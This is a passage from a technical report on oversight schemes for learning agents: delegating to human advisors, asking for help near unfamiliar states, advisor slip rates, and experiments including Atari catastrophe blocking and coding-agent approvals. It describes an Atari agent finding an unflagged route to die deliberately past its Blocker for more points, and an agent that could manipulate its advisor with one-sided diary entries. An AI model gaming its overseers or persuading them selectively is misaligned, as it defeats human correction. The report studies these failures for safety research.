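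The second reduction adds the distance check, so each mistake reduces safety by at most *L*ε, and the total loss of safety is at most *L*ε times the number of mistakes. The agent also asks for help more often, but states on its list with the same answer are mostly more than ε apart, and a bounded space in *n* dimensions can hold only on the order of 1/εⁿ states spaced that far apart.

Plaut and colleagues balance these quantities by setting ε to *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For *n* = 1 and *L* = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures are as follows:

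| Rounds | ε | Mistakes | Total loss of safety | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 billion |

The agent makes more mistakes in a longer run, but each one is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. This is possible only because the agent knows *T*, the number of rounds, from the start and can set its threshold to match. With a trillion rounds ahead, it uses a stricter threshold from the first round than it would with 10,000.

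Plaut and colleagues say that the agent doesn't need to know *T* if it uses a standard trick, restarting the algorithm with a doubled *T* whenever *T* rounds have passed. That works for average regret but seems to fail for total regret. An agent that doesn't know *T* takes the same risks in its first 10,000 rounds however long it goes on to run, so its total risk can't shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. Starting with a very strict threshold would make that early risk small, but the agent would ask more questions.

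### From surviving to earning

So far, the agent's mistakes affect only whether it survives, and the theorem compares the agent with the advisor on the same sequence of states. In an MDP, the agent's actions also determine which states it reaches. The third reduction therefore measures regret by having the agent and the advisor each start from the same initial state and act alone for *T* steps.

An agent can avoid breakages in a particular MDP and still do badly, for example by resting forever. But the second reduction gives a guarantee for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, a single run satisfies all these guarantees, and the proof can use whichever of these payoff functions is convenient.

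Suppose we pick any set of states for each step and define an action's payoff as the probability that it leads into that step's set. The environment satisfies local generalization if borrowing the advisor's action from a state at distance *d* shifts at most *Ld* of the next-state probability, and the payoffs then satisfy it too. If the agent's total loss under such payoffs is at most *R*, its choices have lowered its chance of being in the chosen sets by at most *R* in total. By induction over the steps, the agent is at most *R* less likely than the advisor to be in any given set of states at any step.

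Suppose *R* is 0.03. If the set is "the machine still works", the agent is at most 3 percentage points less likely than the advisor to have a working machine, which limits recklessness. If the set is "on the rich plain at the bottom of a one-way slope", the agent is at most 3 points less likely than the advisor to be there, which limits excessive caution.

The regret splits into two parts. State-based regret comes from the agent being in worse states than the advisor. Since rewards are at most 1, it is at most *R* per step, or *TR* in total. Action-based regret comes from the agent choosing worse actions than the advisor would in the states the agent reaches. It is at most *R* if the rewards also satisfy local generalization, and otherwise at most the number of mistakes. With local generalization, the total regret is at most (*T* + 1)*R*, so it grows more slowly than *T* because *R* goes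 to zero as *T* grows.

To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states. But the agent's regret is still measured relative to the advisor. The agent doesn't use the rewards it receives, so unlike the agent in delegative reinforcement learning, it can't find out that it could do better than an advisor who mostly rests.

### The price of many dimensions

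Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

so the regret per step, and the share of steps on which the agent asks, are of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed to bring both down to 0.1.

| Dimensions | ε at a million steps | Regret per step at a million steps | Steps needed for 0.1 |
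|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 10²² |

At a thousand steps per second, 10²² steps take about 300 billion years. The agent needs so many steps because it has to ask enough questions to cover the space. With points 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten questions, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. With only a million steps, the agent has to treat states 0.28 apart as similar. It then makes about two mistakes, but each may reduce safety by up to 0.28.

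These figures omit *L*, the VC dimension and the logarithm of *T*, which also appear in the regret bound. If *L* and the VC dimension are both 1 and *T* is a million, the logarithm multiplies the figures by about 14. The bound is then 0.44 at *n* = 1. From *n* = 2 onwards it is above 1, which makes it useless.

Traps don't seem to be the reason for the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, even though it covers infinite environments in which the agent can recover from every mistake. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One obstacle is that the version for smooth states keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the policy set. For a million steps, the proof's upper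 limit on the number of policies is 41 million at VC dimension 1 and about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ at VC dimension 2.

Earlier work avoided the dependence on dimension by assuming finitely many states. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent ask for roll-outs, which are trial runs from the current state. According to Plaut and colleagues, its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states and also depends on γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be in the particular environment. In the worst case, both the regret bound and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to time, so there is no guarantee. The bound in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* covers the worst irreversible actions, as long as local generalization holds.

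With finitely many states and enough time, an agent can ask once in every state and never needs to judge similarity. For a machine with 1,000 states, the agent needs 1,000 answers. But a precise thermometer may never show exactly the same reading twice. Rounding the readings makes the number of states finite, but ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. Rounding also requires the agent to assume that all readings in the same cell are equally safe.

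### A trap's edge between two similar states

The agent can take a fatal step without asking if the edge of a trap lies between two states that it treats as similar. Suppose that pressing run is harmless up to a reading of 0.6 and always breaks the machine above it. Over a million steps, ε is 0.001. The agent has asked at 0.5995, where the advisor pressed run, and at 0.6010, where the advisor rested. The learner assumes that the advisor switches halfway between these readings, at 0.60025, so it proposes run at 0.6002. The nearest "run" answer is only 0.0007 away, which is less than ε, so the agent presses run without asking and the machine breaks.

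If the readings are spread evenly, a reading falls in the fatal strip between 0.6 and 0.60025 about once in 4,000 steps. The agent makes a random check on about 3% of steps. It has a more than 80% chance of breaking the machine before any check falls between the two known answers.

The theorem doesn't cover this machine, because no finite *L* satisfies local generalization when the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. It does cover a very steep edge, but the bound is weak. If the risk climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.0001, *L* is 10,000, and the bound on the total loss of safety at a million steps is 300 instead of 0.03. The bound falls to 0.01 only at about 10²⁴ steps, when ε is far smaller than the width of the edge.

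The rover that relied on a slightly low limit on the rate of change made the same kind of error, but its designer had to write the limit down and could have questioned it. This agent never uses *L*, which makes the algorithm easier to run, but the agent therefore behaves the same way whether *L* is 1 or 10,000. Its calculations don't show whether the bound is useful yet.

In this example, the agent could protect itself by asking whenever the state lies between a known "run" and a known "rest". Each answer would narrow the gap, so the agent would ask only about 14 more questions over a million steps. This works because the advisor switches between "run" and "rest" only once. If the machine instead shakes itself apart between 0.6000 and 0.6001 but runs safely on either side, every nearby answer may be "run". Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, no algorithm that asks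 in a vanishing share of rounds can reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the states are smooth and the VC dimension is finite.

They answer that the distance should reflect what matters. They give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, a good description of the states would place the two far apart. This is right, but whoever builds that description has to know where the risk jumps, or at least that it might. Otherwise the agent is again relying on a model that may be slightly wrong, this time to measure distance.

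Distance also doesn't help when the agent can't tell two states apart, as with the machine that has no thermometer. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

It also assumes that the agent computes distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built one, and they list a more realistic model of detectors as future work. They would also like agents to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Such an agent might notice the machine rattling at 0.5999 and ask before going any higher. The present agent learns only from the advisor's answers, so it would ignore the rattle.

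## How reliable the advisor must be

An agent that learns from its advisor's answers also learns from the wrong ones. The schemes make different assumptions about the advisor, and a fatal mistake by the advisor affects each scheme differently.

| Agent | What the theorem assumes of the advisor | Guarantee | If the advisor errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating agent that sees no rewards | The advisor's most frequent action is optimal, and costly actions are exponentially rarer | Regret goes to zero | The theorem tolerates a risk of ruin that shrinks as the horizon grows, but not a fixed one |
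| Delegating agent that sees rewards (Kosoy) | The advisor never takes an unsafe action and takes an optimal one with probability above ε | Regret goes to zero, with few delegations | The theorem gives no guarantee, however rare the errors |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The advisor's policy is on a countable list | The agent eventually does at least as well as the advisor and is unlikely to be the first to cause a given event | The advisor may cause the event, and the agent may then repeat it |
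| Agent that asks in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | The advisor's policy belongs to a known, simple set, and answers carry over to similar states | The agent does nearly as well as the advisor | The agent does nearly as badly as the advisor |

Kosoy thought the assumption in the first row was rather strong, so she replaced it with the one in the second row. The second assumption is weaker, except that it allows no fatal mistakes.

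The theorems in the last two rows assume almost nothing about the advisor's competence, so they still hold when the advisor errs, but they guarantee less. Suppose the advisor's recommended actions carry a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step. Working alone for a million steps, the advisor would survive with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, and an agent that does nearly as well is also nearly certain to be ruined. As before, a 99% chance of surviving that long requires a risk of about one in 100 million per step.

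### What slips cost

A delegating agent could manage with a much less reliable advisor, because the advisor acts only when the agent consults it. If each consultation has an independent probability *r* of ending in a fatal slip, the chance of at least one in *n* consultations is

$$1-(1-r)^{n}$$

If an agent consults its advisor 1,000 times and the advisor's slip rate is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one slip is about 9.5%. Keeping that chance under 1% requires a slip rate of about one in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the tolerable slip rate is the acceptable total risk divided by the number of consultations.

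Applied to the earlier examples, this rule gives very different requirements. The first two counts leave out constants, so they are only rough.

| Agent | Consultations | Slip rate for a 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating, horizon of a trillion steps | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Asking in unfamiliar states, a million steps, one dimension | 32,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.99, horizon of 10,000 | 184,000 | 1 in 18 million |

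The last figure is high because the advisor has to make all the harmless presses that the pessimistic agent needs to see.

The advisor's slips are fatal only when a fatal action is available. If one is available in only 50 of the 1,000 consultations, a slip rate of one in 10,000 gives a total risk of 0.5%. But an agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what is dangerous, so many of its consultations will happen near a suspected trap.

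The formula also assumes that slips are independent, like a finger landing on the wrong button, but a false belief persists from one consultation to the next. If there is a 1% chance that the advisor is mistaken about which button is fatal, the risk is about 1% whether the agent consults once or 1,000 times. Requiring two advisors to agree would cut a slip rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100 million if their slips were independent, but it would not protect against a false belief they share.

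### Why a tiny slip rate breaks the delegation test

The slip arithmetic assumes that a slip does only its own damage and that the agent otherwise learns the right lesson, which is false for the delegating agent. Kosoy's paper doesn't cover an advisor who slips, so the argument in this subsection is this report's own, derived from the published algorithm.

The agent delegates to the advisor when at least one remaining hypothesis assigns zero probability to the advisor taking the proposed action. It then updates its weights on the hypotheses based on the advisor's choice. Both steps depend on whether a hypothesis assigns an action exactly zero probability or only a very small one.

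Suppose first that the hypotheses allow for slips. On the machine with a red and a blue button, the advisor presses the fatal button once in a million steps and the safe one otherwise, and both hypotheses include this. Red is in fact safe. At the start of the first interval, the agent has an even chance of drawing the hypothesis that blue is safe, in which case it considers pressing blue. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor presses blue with probability one in a million. This isn't zero, so blue passes the test and the agent presses it. The machine therefore breaks on the first step with probability one half, as it would with no advisor. A single consultation would have identified the safe button with near certainty, but the agent never consults the advisor because both buttons pass the test.

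This happens when the fatal action is best under some incorrect hypothesis. The force button isn't the best action under any hypothesis about the original machine, so the agent wouldn't normally consider it. But if the agent eliminates its drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it may take any action that passes the test until the next draw. The published pseudocode has no rule for ranking those actions, so the agent could choose force.

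Now suppose the hypotheses don't allow for mistakes by the advisor. The machine has a green button, worth 0.8, and a run button, worth 1. Under the first hypothesis, run is harmless, and the advisor presses it on 10% of steps and green on the rest. Under the second, run breaks the machine one time in a thousand, and the advisor always presses green. The second is true, except that the advisor presses run by mistake once in 10,000 presses.

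If this happens during a delegation, the machine probably survives. But the press had probability zero under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis's weight drops to zero permanently. The agent is then certain that run is harmless and keeps pressing it until the machine breaks, which takes 1,000 steps on average.

With equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the agent needs 21 delegations to discard the first hypothesis, as it did with the screw behind the dial. The chance of a slip in that time is about 0.2%. The chance that a slip itself breaks the machine is about two in a million, so the agent's false conclusion multiplies the danger by roughly a thousand. With η = 0.0001, the agent would need 88 delegations, and the chance of a slip would rise to about 0.9%.

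Including both kinds of hypothesis would not solve the problem either. The strict hypotheses would make the agent delegate when it should, but only until the advisor's first slip eliminated the ones that were right about the machine. The remaining hypotheses would all allow for slips, so every action that the advisor might take by accident would pass the test.

For a fixed slip rate, the guarantee also weakens as the horizon grows. The theorem's limit on delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so an agent that uses every delegation it is allowed will eventually see a slip. To offset this, the slip rate would have to shrink faster than the limit grows.

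One possible repair is to replace the zero in the test with a threshold. For example, the agent could delegate whenever some remaining hypothesis gives the action a probability below 1%, with every hypothesis allowing for slips at a rate of one in 10,000. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, one slip onto run shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favor of run being harmless. With η = 0.0001, the true hypothesis survives the slip, the agent keeps delegating, and about 66 presses of green bring the odds back to even. With η = 0.01, the agent discards the true hypothesis at once. The repair works only if the advisor takes good actions much more often than fatal ones and the designer knows roughly how often each occurs. The 2019 proof doesn't cover this repair, because it assumes an advisor who never does anything unsafe.

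The pessimistic agent concludes much less from one press, because it updates its world-models only on what happens after an action, not on the advisor's choices. From a slip, it learns that the advisor sometimes presses run and that the machine survived one press. That is very weak evidence of safety, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still avoids run. The drawback is that it doesn't treat the advisor's restraint as evidence about the machine either, which is partly why it needs so many demonstrations.

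The agent that asks in unfamiliar states adds the advisor's mistaken answer to its list. From then on it treats "run" as familiar near that reading, so the distance check no longer protects it there. The mistake does harm only if the agent's learner also proposes "run" in those states.

### A theorem that tolerates some slips

Kosoy had already proved a result for advisors who sometimes fail. MIRI notes that this is one of several results she left out of the 2019 paper. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* starts from a problem with requiring the advisor to be sane. Suppose a disaster is already on its way and has a small chance of striking at each step. Every delay then loses some long-run value, so a sane advisor would have to respond perfectly from the first moment, and an advisor who could do that would hardly need the agent.

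The post therefore divides the uncorrupt states into dangerous ones, where the disaster may still happen, and safe ones, where somebody has prevented it. At each step in a dangerous state, the environment and the advisor may each do anything with probability δ. In safe states the advisor must still be fully sane.

The agent gets from one to the other in some expected number of steps under the best policy, the mitigation time τ. With *H* for the horizon, the bound on normalized regret is of order

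$$\delta H\left(\frac{\tau}{H}\right)^{1/4}$$

provided that τ is much shorter than the horizon and that the disaster would strike many times within one horizon if it could recur.

The proof of the bound starts with an imaginary world that leaves out the failures of probability δ. The ordinary delegation theorem applies there and gives a regret of order (τ/*H*)^(1/4). In the proof, the agent gets a higher reward in safe states than in dangerous ones, so low regret limits its time in danger to about τ steps plus the regret times *H*. Each of those steps has a chance of order δ of departing from the imaginary world, and multiplying that chance by the number of steps gives the bound. With a horizon of a trillion steps, a mitigation time of 10,000 and δ = 10⁻¹¹, the bound is 0.1, ignoring constants. If nobody acted, the disaster would happen about ten times in that period.

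The proof keeps slips unlikely during the limited time that the agent spends in danger, and counts the cases in which one occurs as failures. It doesn't rely on the agent learning to interpret slips correctly. Because this only works for a limited time, the proof can't allow slips in safe states, where the agent stays forever.

The post's example resembles a combination lock. Someone must enter a code of *n* binary digits, and at every step disaster happens with probability 1/*n*⁵. While the code is incomplete, the advisor enters 0, enters 1 or erases a digit, each with equal probability. If the full code is correct, the advisor has probability ε of pressing a key that completes the task, and otherwise erases a digit. If the full code is wrong, pressing that key would be fatal, and the advisor does so only by mistake, with probability 1/*n*⁵.

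For a 20-digit code, the disaster happens once in 3.2 million steps. There are about a million codes, and with ε = 0.1, an advisor working alone is ruined before it finds the right one more than nine times in ten. An agent with a list of 100 candidate codes can enter one, delegate to see whether the advisor completes the task, and move on to the next if the advisor keeps erasing. If the agent spends about 100 steps on each candidate, its total risk is under 1%. The agent can find the right plan but can't be sure of it, so it relies on the advisor, which can't find the plan itself, to recognize it. The post compares this to a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for agents that take the actions their overseer would approve of.

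The post argues that requiring the advisor to be fully sane in the safe states is more plausible than it sounds. The agent only has to bring about some arrangement that the advisor would endorse and in which no disaster is pending. That arrangement may even involve replacing the agent with others and shutting it down, after which its actions have no effect and every policy is equally good. This defends the requirement only if such an arrangement exists and the agent's list of hypotheses describes it correctly. A calm state doesn't qualify if the advisor could still press a fatal button by accident.

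### Limiting how far the agent departs from the advisor

In replies to readers, Kosoy sketched a way to allow for slips everywhere. It drops the yes-or-no test and limits how much more often than the advisor the agent may take any action. If υ is the advisor's policy and π the agent's, the rule in its simplest form is

$$\pi(a\mid h)\le C\,\upsilon(a\mid h)\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and history } h$$

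Kosoy had in mind a measure like the infinity-Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. She borrowed the idea from quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best-rated fraction of what a trusted policy would do. A quantilizer that chooses from the best tenth never makes any action more than ten times as likely as the trusted policy does.

Suppose the advisor's chance of entering a trap is at most δ per step in any situation. The agent's chance is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that it takes the action times the probability that the action leads into a trap. The agent is at most *C* times as likely as the advisor to take any action, so each term is at most *C* times the advisor's. The agent's risk is therefore at most *C*δ per step and *C*δ*T* over *T* steps. With *C* = 10 and δ equal to one in a million, that is at most one in 100,000 per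 step and 10% over 10,000 steps. The bound holds even if the agent's model wrongly predicts that a trap is highly rewarding.

The rule also limits what the agent can gain. If the advisor runs the machine on 1% of steps and otherwise rests, the agent may run it on at most 10%, so it earns 0.1 instead of 1. Running the machine at every step requires *C* = 100, which raises the bound on the agent's risk over 10,000 steps to 100%. Kosoy, who described the agent as imitating the advisor on the advisor's best day, therefore expected it to approach the best policy that the limit allows, which may be much worse than the best policy overall.

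The bound is a worst case, because an agent that knows which button is fatal can use its extra freedom on run and never press the fatal one. The limit protects an agent whose model is wrong, and the designer has to choose *C* without knowing whether the model is wrong.

δ must also hold in every situation the agent reaches, but the designer can probably judge the advisor only in the situations it usually gets into. A stricter version avoids this problem by limiting the ratio for whole histories. If no sequence of 10,000 steps is more than ten times as likely under the agent as under the advisor, the agent's total risk is at most ten times the advisor's, which is again 10% in the example. Spread evenly, this limit lets the agent make any action only about 1.0002 times as likely as the advisor would at each step. The agent could instead imitate the advisor almost everywhere and deviate more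 in a few important choices.

The second difficulty is that the agent must know the advisor's real probabilities. Suppose its model puts the advisor's chance of pressing the fatal button at one in 10,000 per step, when the real chance is one in a million. The limit with *C* = 10 then lets the agent press the button once in a thousand steps on average, and the machine is unlikely to last 10,000 steps. By the rule of three, confirming that a slip rate is below one in a million takes about three million slip-free observations.

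Cohen and colleagues found a limit on KL divergence unreliable. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's action probability to the advisor's, so limiting it is looser than capping the ratio itself. Capping the ratio at 10 keeps the KL divergence per step below about 2.3, but a KL limit of 2.3 would let the agent take a one-in-a-million action on a fifth of its steps, 200,000 times as often as the advisor. Kosoy's version avoids this weakness but still fails if the learned model overestimates how likely the advisor is to take the fatal action. Measuring the limit from the pessimistic imitator would address this problem.

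### Situations the advisor doesn't understand

One critic asked why anyone should expect the advisor to be sane once the agent has changed the world. If the agent delegates halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who knows nothing about reactors may cause a disaster, even if they never caused one when working alone.

Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem. Even an agent that had acted exactly as the advisor would have couldn't simply hand over, because the advisor wouldn't know the reasons for its actions so far. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, as part of the environment that both can see. A sensible advisor wouldn't start on a reactor without writing an explanation in the diary, so an agent that does only what the advisor might do would have to write one too. The designer would build in the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects.

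The critic replied that this amounts to requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy agreed but considered it an advantage that the transparency follows from the delegation scheme and doesn't need a separate technique.

The diary seems to help with the problem of handing over, because it gives the advisor information it would otherwise lack. It helps less with persuasion. Kosoy noted that the agent can only write explanations that the advisor might have written, which rules out some forms of manipulation, but she conceded that this isn't enough, since the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it. She hoped that a method based on debate would help.

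The problem is worse when the agent searches for explanations that will convince the advisor. If the advisor wrongly accepts one bad plan in a thousand and the agent searches through a thousand bad plans, there is a 63% chance that the advisor would accept at least one. Measuring the slip rate on the advisor's own plans would not reveal this. The assumption that writing has no side effects covers only the act of writing, but a persuasive entry also changes what the advisor does next.

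### Shah's questions

Shah raised a related objection. Suppose the agent is rewarded for making paperclips, and it builds a complicated gadget that the advisor doesn't recognize as a self-replicating robot. Shah doubted that delegation would help, and asked whether the scheme is any safer than having people review all of the agent's actions, or perhaps only reduces the work of reviewing them.

Kosoy answered that the current version is more or less that, but that the review is conservative. The advisor wouldn't build a strange device that it didn't understand, so the agent isn't allowed to build one either. The softer version would only limit departures, without dividing actions into permitted and forbidden ones.

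Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is too complicated for the person to ever stumble into. An advisor whose behavior sets the standard doesn't have to spot the danger, as a reviewer would, but only has to be unlikely to create it. However, the delegation test checks one action at a time. Suppose building a dangerous device takes 100 steps, and the advisor would take each step with probability 0.1. The agent may take all 100, although the advisor would complete the sequence only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The agent is then safe only if the advisor would refuse to switch on a device that the advisor doesn't understand. A limit on whole histories would rule out the sequence, which is a reason to prefer that version despite its drawbacks.

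Using the advisor less often also helps safety, because an advisor who acts on 1,000 steps has far fewer chances to slip than one who acts on a million. Kosoy's concession therefore weakens safety less than it seems to, provided that the agent doesn't misinterpret the slips that do occur.

Shah suspected that the main difficulty is including the true hypothesis among those the agent considers. Kosoy replied that these hypotheses should eventually come from something like a universal prior, or whatever replaces it in a system that is both general and efficient. She argued that any system powerful enough to be dangerous must already model people well, so modeling the advisor shouldn't be much harder. Shah disagreed. He expected many more hypotheses to produce capable behavior than to produce capable and safe behavior, and he doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior or anything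 resembling a universal one. Kosoy answered that she studies the properties of algorithms and uses "prior" for whatever distribution gives an algorithm its best average regret bound, whether or not a designer wrote it down. She also expected any reasonable learner to favor simple hypotheses.

This reply addresses whether the true hypothesis could be on the list. It doesn't show that the agent will give that hypothesis enough weight, and an agent's capability is a poor guide to whether it will do so when the hypothesis involves slips. A model of the advisor that leaves out a slip rate of one in a million is almost perfect for every other purpose. Each answer without a slip favors that model by one part in a million, so after 1,000 such answers the agent has learned practically nothing about whether slips are possible. The delegation test still depends on the agent being right about them. Shah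 seems to have the stronger argument on this question.

Shah also questioned the focus on traps because he thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He worried much more about one that did so on purpose. Kosoy replied that, viewed from the right perspective, most intentional catastrophes also come from ignorance. An agent that tampers with its reward channel doesn't know the true model of corruption, and an agent misled by a malign hypothesis doesn't know that the hypothesis is false. Her main exception was a hostile process within the agent's own computation that acts outside the formal boundary between agent and environment. Breaking that boundary would destroy the agent as the theory defines it, so she would class that as a trap too.

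Shah found this reasonable at a high level but struggled to connect it to the mathematics, because the scheme he had read about maximizes a fixed reward. The version with corrupt states addresses that complaint, although it protects the agent by keeping it away from all of them.

Kosoy's reply works for a perfectly sane advisor, because the delegation test gives the same result whatever made the agent consider a fatal action. The reply is less convincing if the advisor can slip. An agent that errs by accident may never consider the one fatal action that the advisor takes once in a million steps. A malign hypothesis can lead the agent to exactly that action, and if the remaining hypotheses allow for slips, the action passes the test. The limit on departures is more robust, because the bound *C*δ applies to every policy that stays within the limit, including one chosen to do harm.

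## What tests and incidents with working agents show

In 2017, while Kosoy was working out the first delegation theorems, four other researchers tried a cruder form of human help on agents learning to play video games.

### Blocking catastrophes by hand

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games. The agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and checked every action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game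 at full speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. This fiftyfold improvement would be of little use against an irreversible trap, because the agent would survive for 10,000 frames on average and it trained for more than 16 million.

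The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. An agent trained this way learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill while it trains on others. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off both learning and randomness, the agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions. The agents in the theorems don't forget in this way, because they never reconsider a hypothesis they have ruled out.

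Oversight failed in Road Runner for two reasons. The first was that the agent had an incentive to die. If it lost a life at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker didn't classify this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had found errors in the model of the advisor, much as the planner discussed earlier seeks out errors in its own model.

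The second reason was human labeling error. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few labeling mistakes had therefore caused most of the remaining deaths, long after the people who made them had stopped watching.

The less often the agent gets into danger, the more human time the method takes. In Pong, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. The agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, so collecting the examples took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with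 many ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year. They suggested that the person could rest while the agent was far from danger, but only if the rule for calling the person back never missed a new kind of catastrophe.

All three catastrophes were also of an easy kind, because the player can still avoid them at the last moment, so the person only had to see one coming. Catching a mistake that becomes fatal hundreds of frames later would require an overseer who understood the game much better.

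### Agents that decide when to ask

Later experiments tested rules for calling the person back. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and kept running. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

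The advisor was a second agent that had trained on the altered levels. The first agent asked it for an action whenever a measure of its uncertainty passed a threshold. Across 1,000 levels, the agent did better with help than without it, and about equally well with each of five such measures, all based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. But it mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

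Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector of unusual inputs. On raw images it barely beat the first five measures, perhaps because the coin is so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests for help were unrelated to the coin. An agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the best of these methods and clearly better than the five measures.

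To find out what was possible, the researchers trained two more policies on the altered levels with the advisor present, which no real deployment would allow. Both easily beat all the other methods. The policy that received the images asked the advisor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the first agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

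In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 23 methods, more than 2,600 trained policies and 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice agent that had mastered its training tasks faced altered versions of them, and decided at every step whether to act or to hand control to a simulated expert for a penalty. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a tuned frequency, again beat more elaborate methods in several. Methods based on the novice's confidence did significantly better than the detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments. A policy trained with access to the expert and the altered tasks did much better than the best practical method in 10 of the 19.

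The success of random asking doesn't carry over to traps. In these games, an agent that misses a coin loses one level and starts another. Suppose instead that an agent must pass ten points where it would take a fatal step unless it asked for help. If it asks at each step with probability 30%, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Good average performance shows that help is useful, but it is very weak evidence that the agent will ask when a mistake would be fatal.

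An agent with a limited budget for advice can use it up before it needs advice most, as happened in a pilot run in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). By the time the environment changed, the agent had used nearly all its budget and could make only 1.0 to 1.6 more requests on average. A version that reused stored advice until a check rejected it took 150 episodes to recover, compared with 92 for a version that stored nothing. With so few requests left, the run couldn't show which way of discarding old advice is better.

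In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on records of earlier interventions to ask its human supervisor for help when help is likely to be useful. In live exploration missions, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. Novice supervisors got more support, and experts did no worse. This is a sensible use of a supervisor's attention, but the robot learns from failures that somebody has already dealt with, so its training records contain no examples of traps that nobody has met.

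### Who checks a coding agent

Coding agents are language models that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many can delete files, change databases and send data elsewhere. The usual safeguard has been to ask the user before each risky command, and the developers of the two best-known systems have published figures on how well this works.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when a question takes some thought. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all the individual requests.

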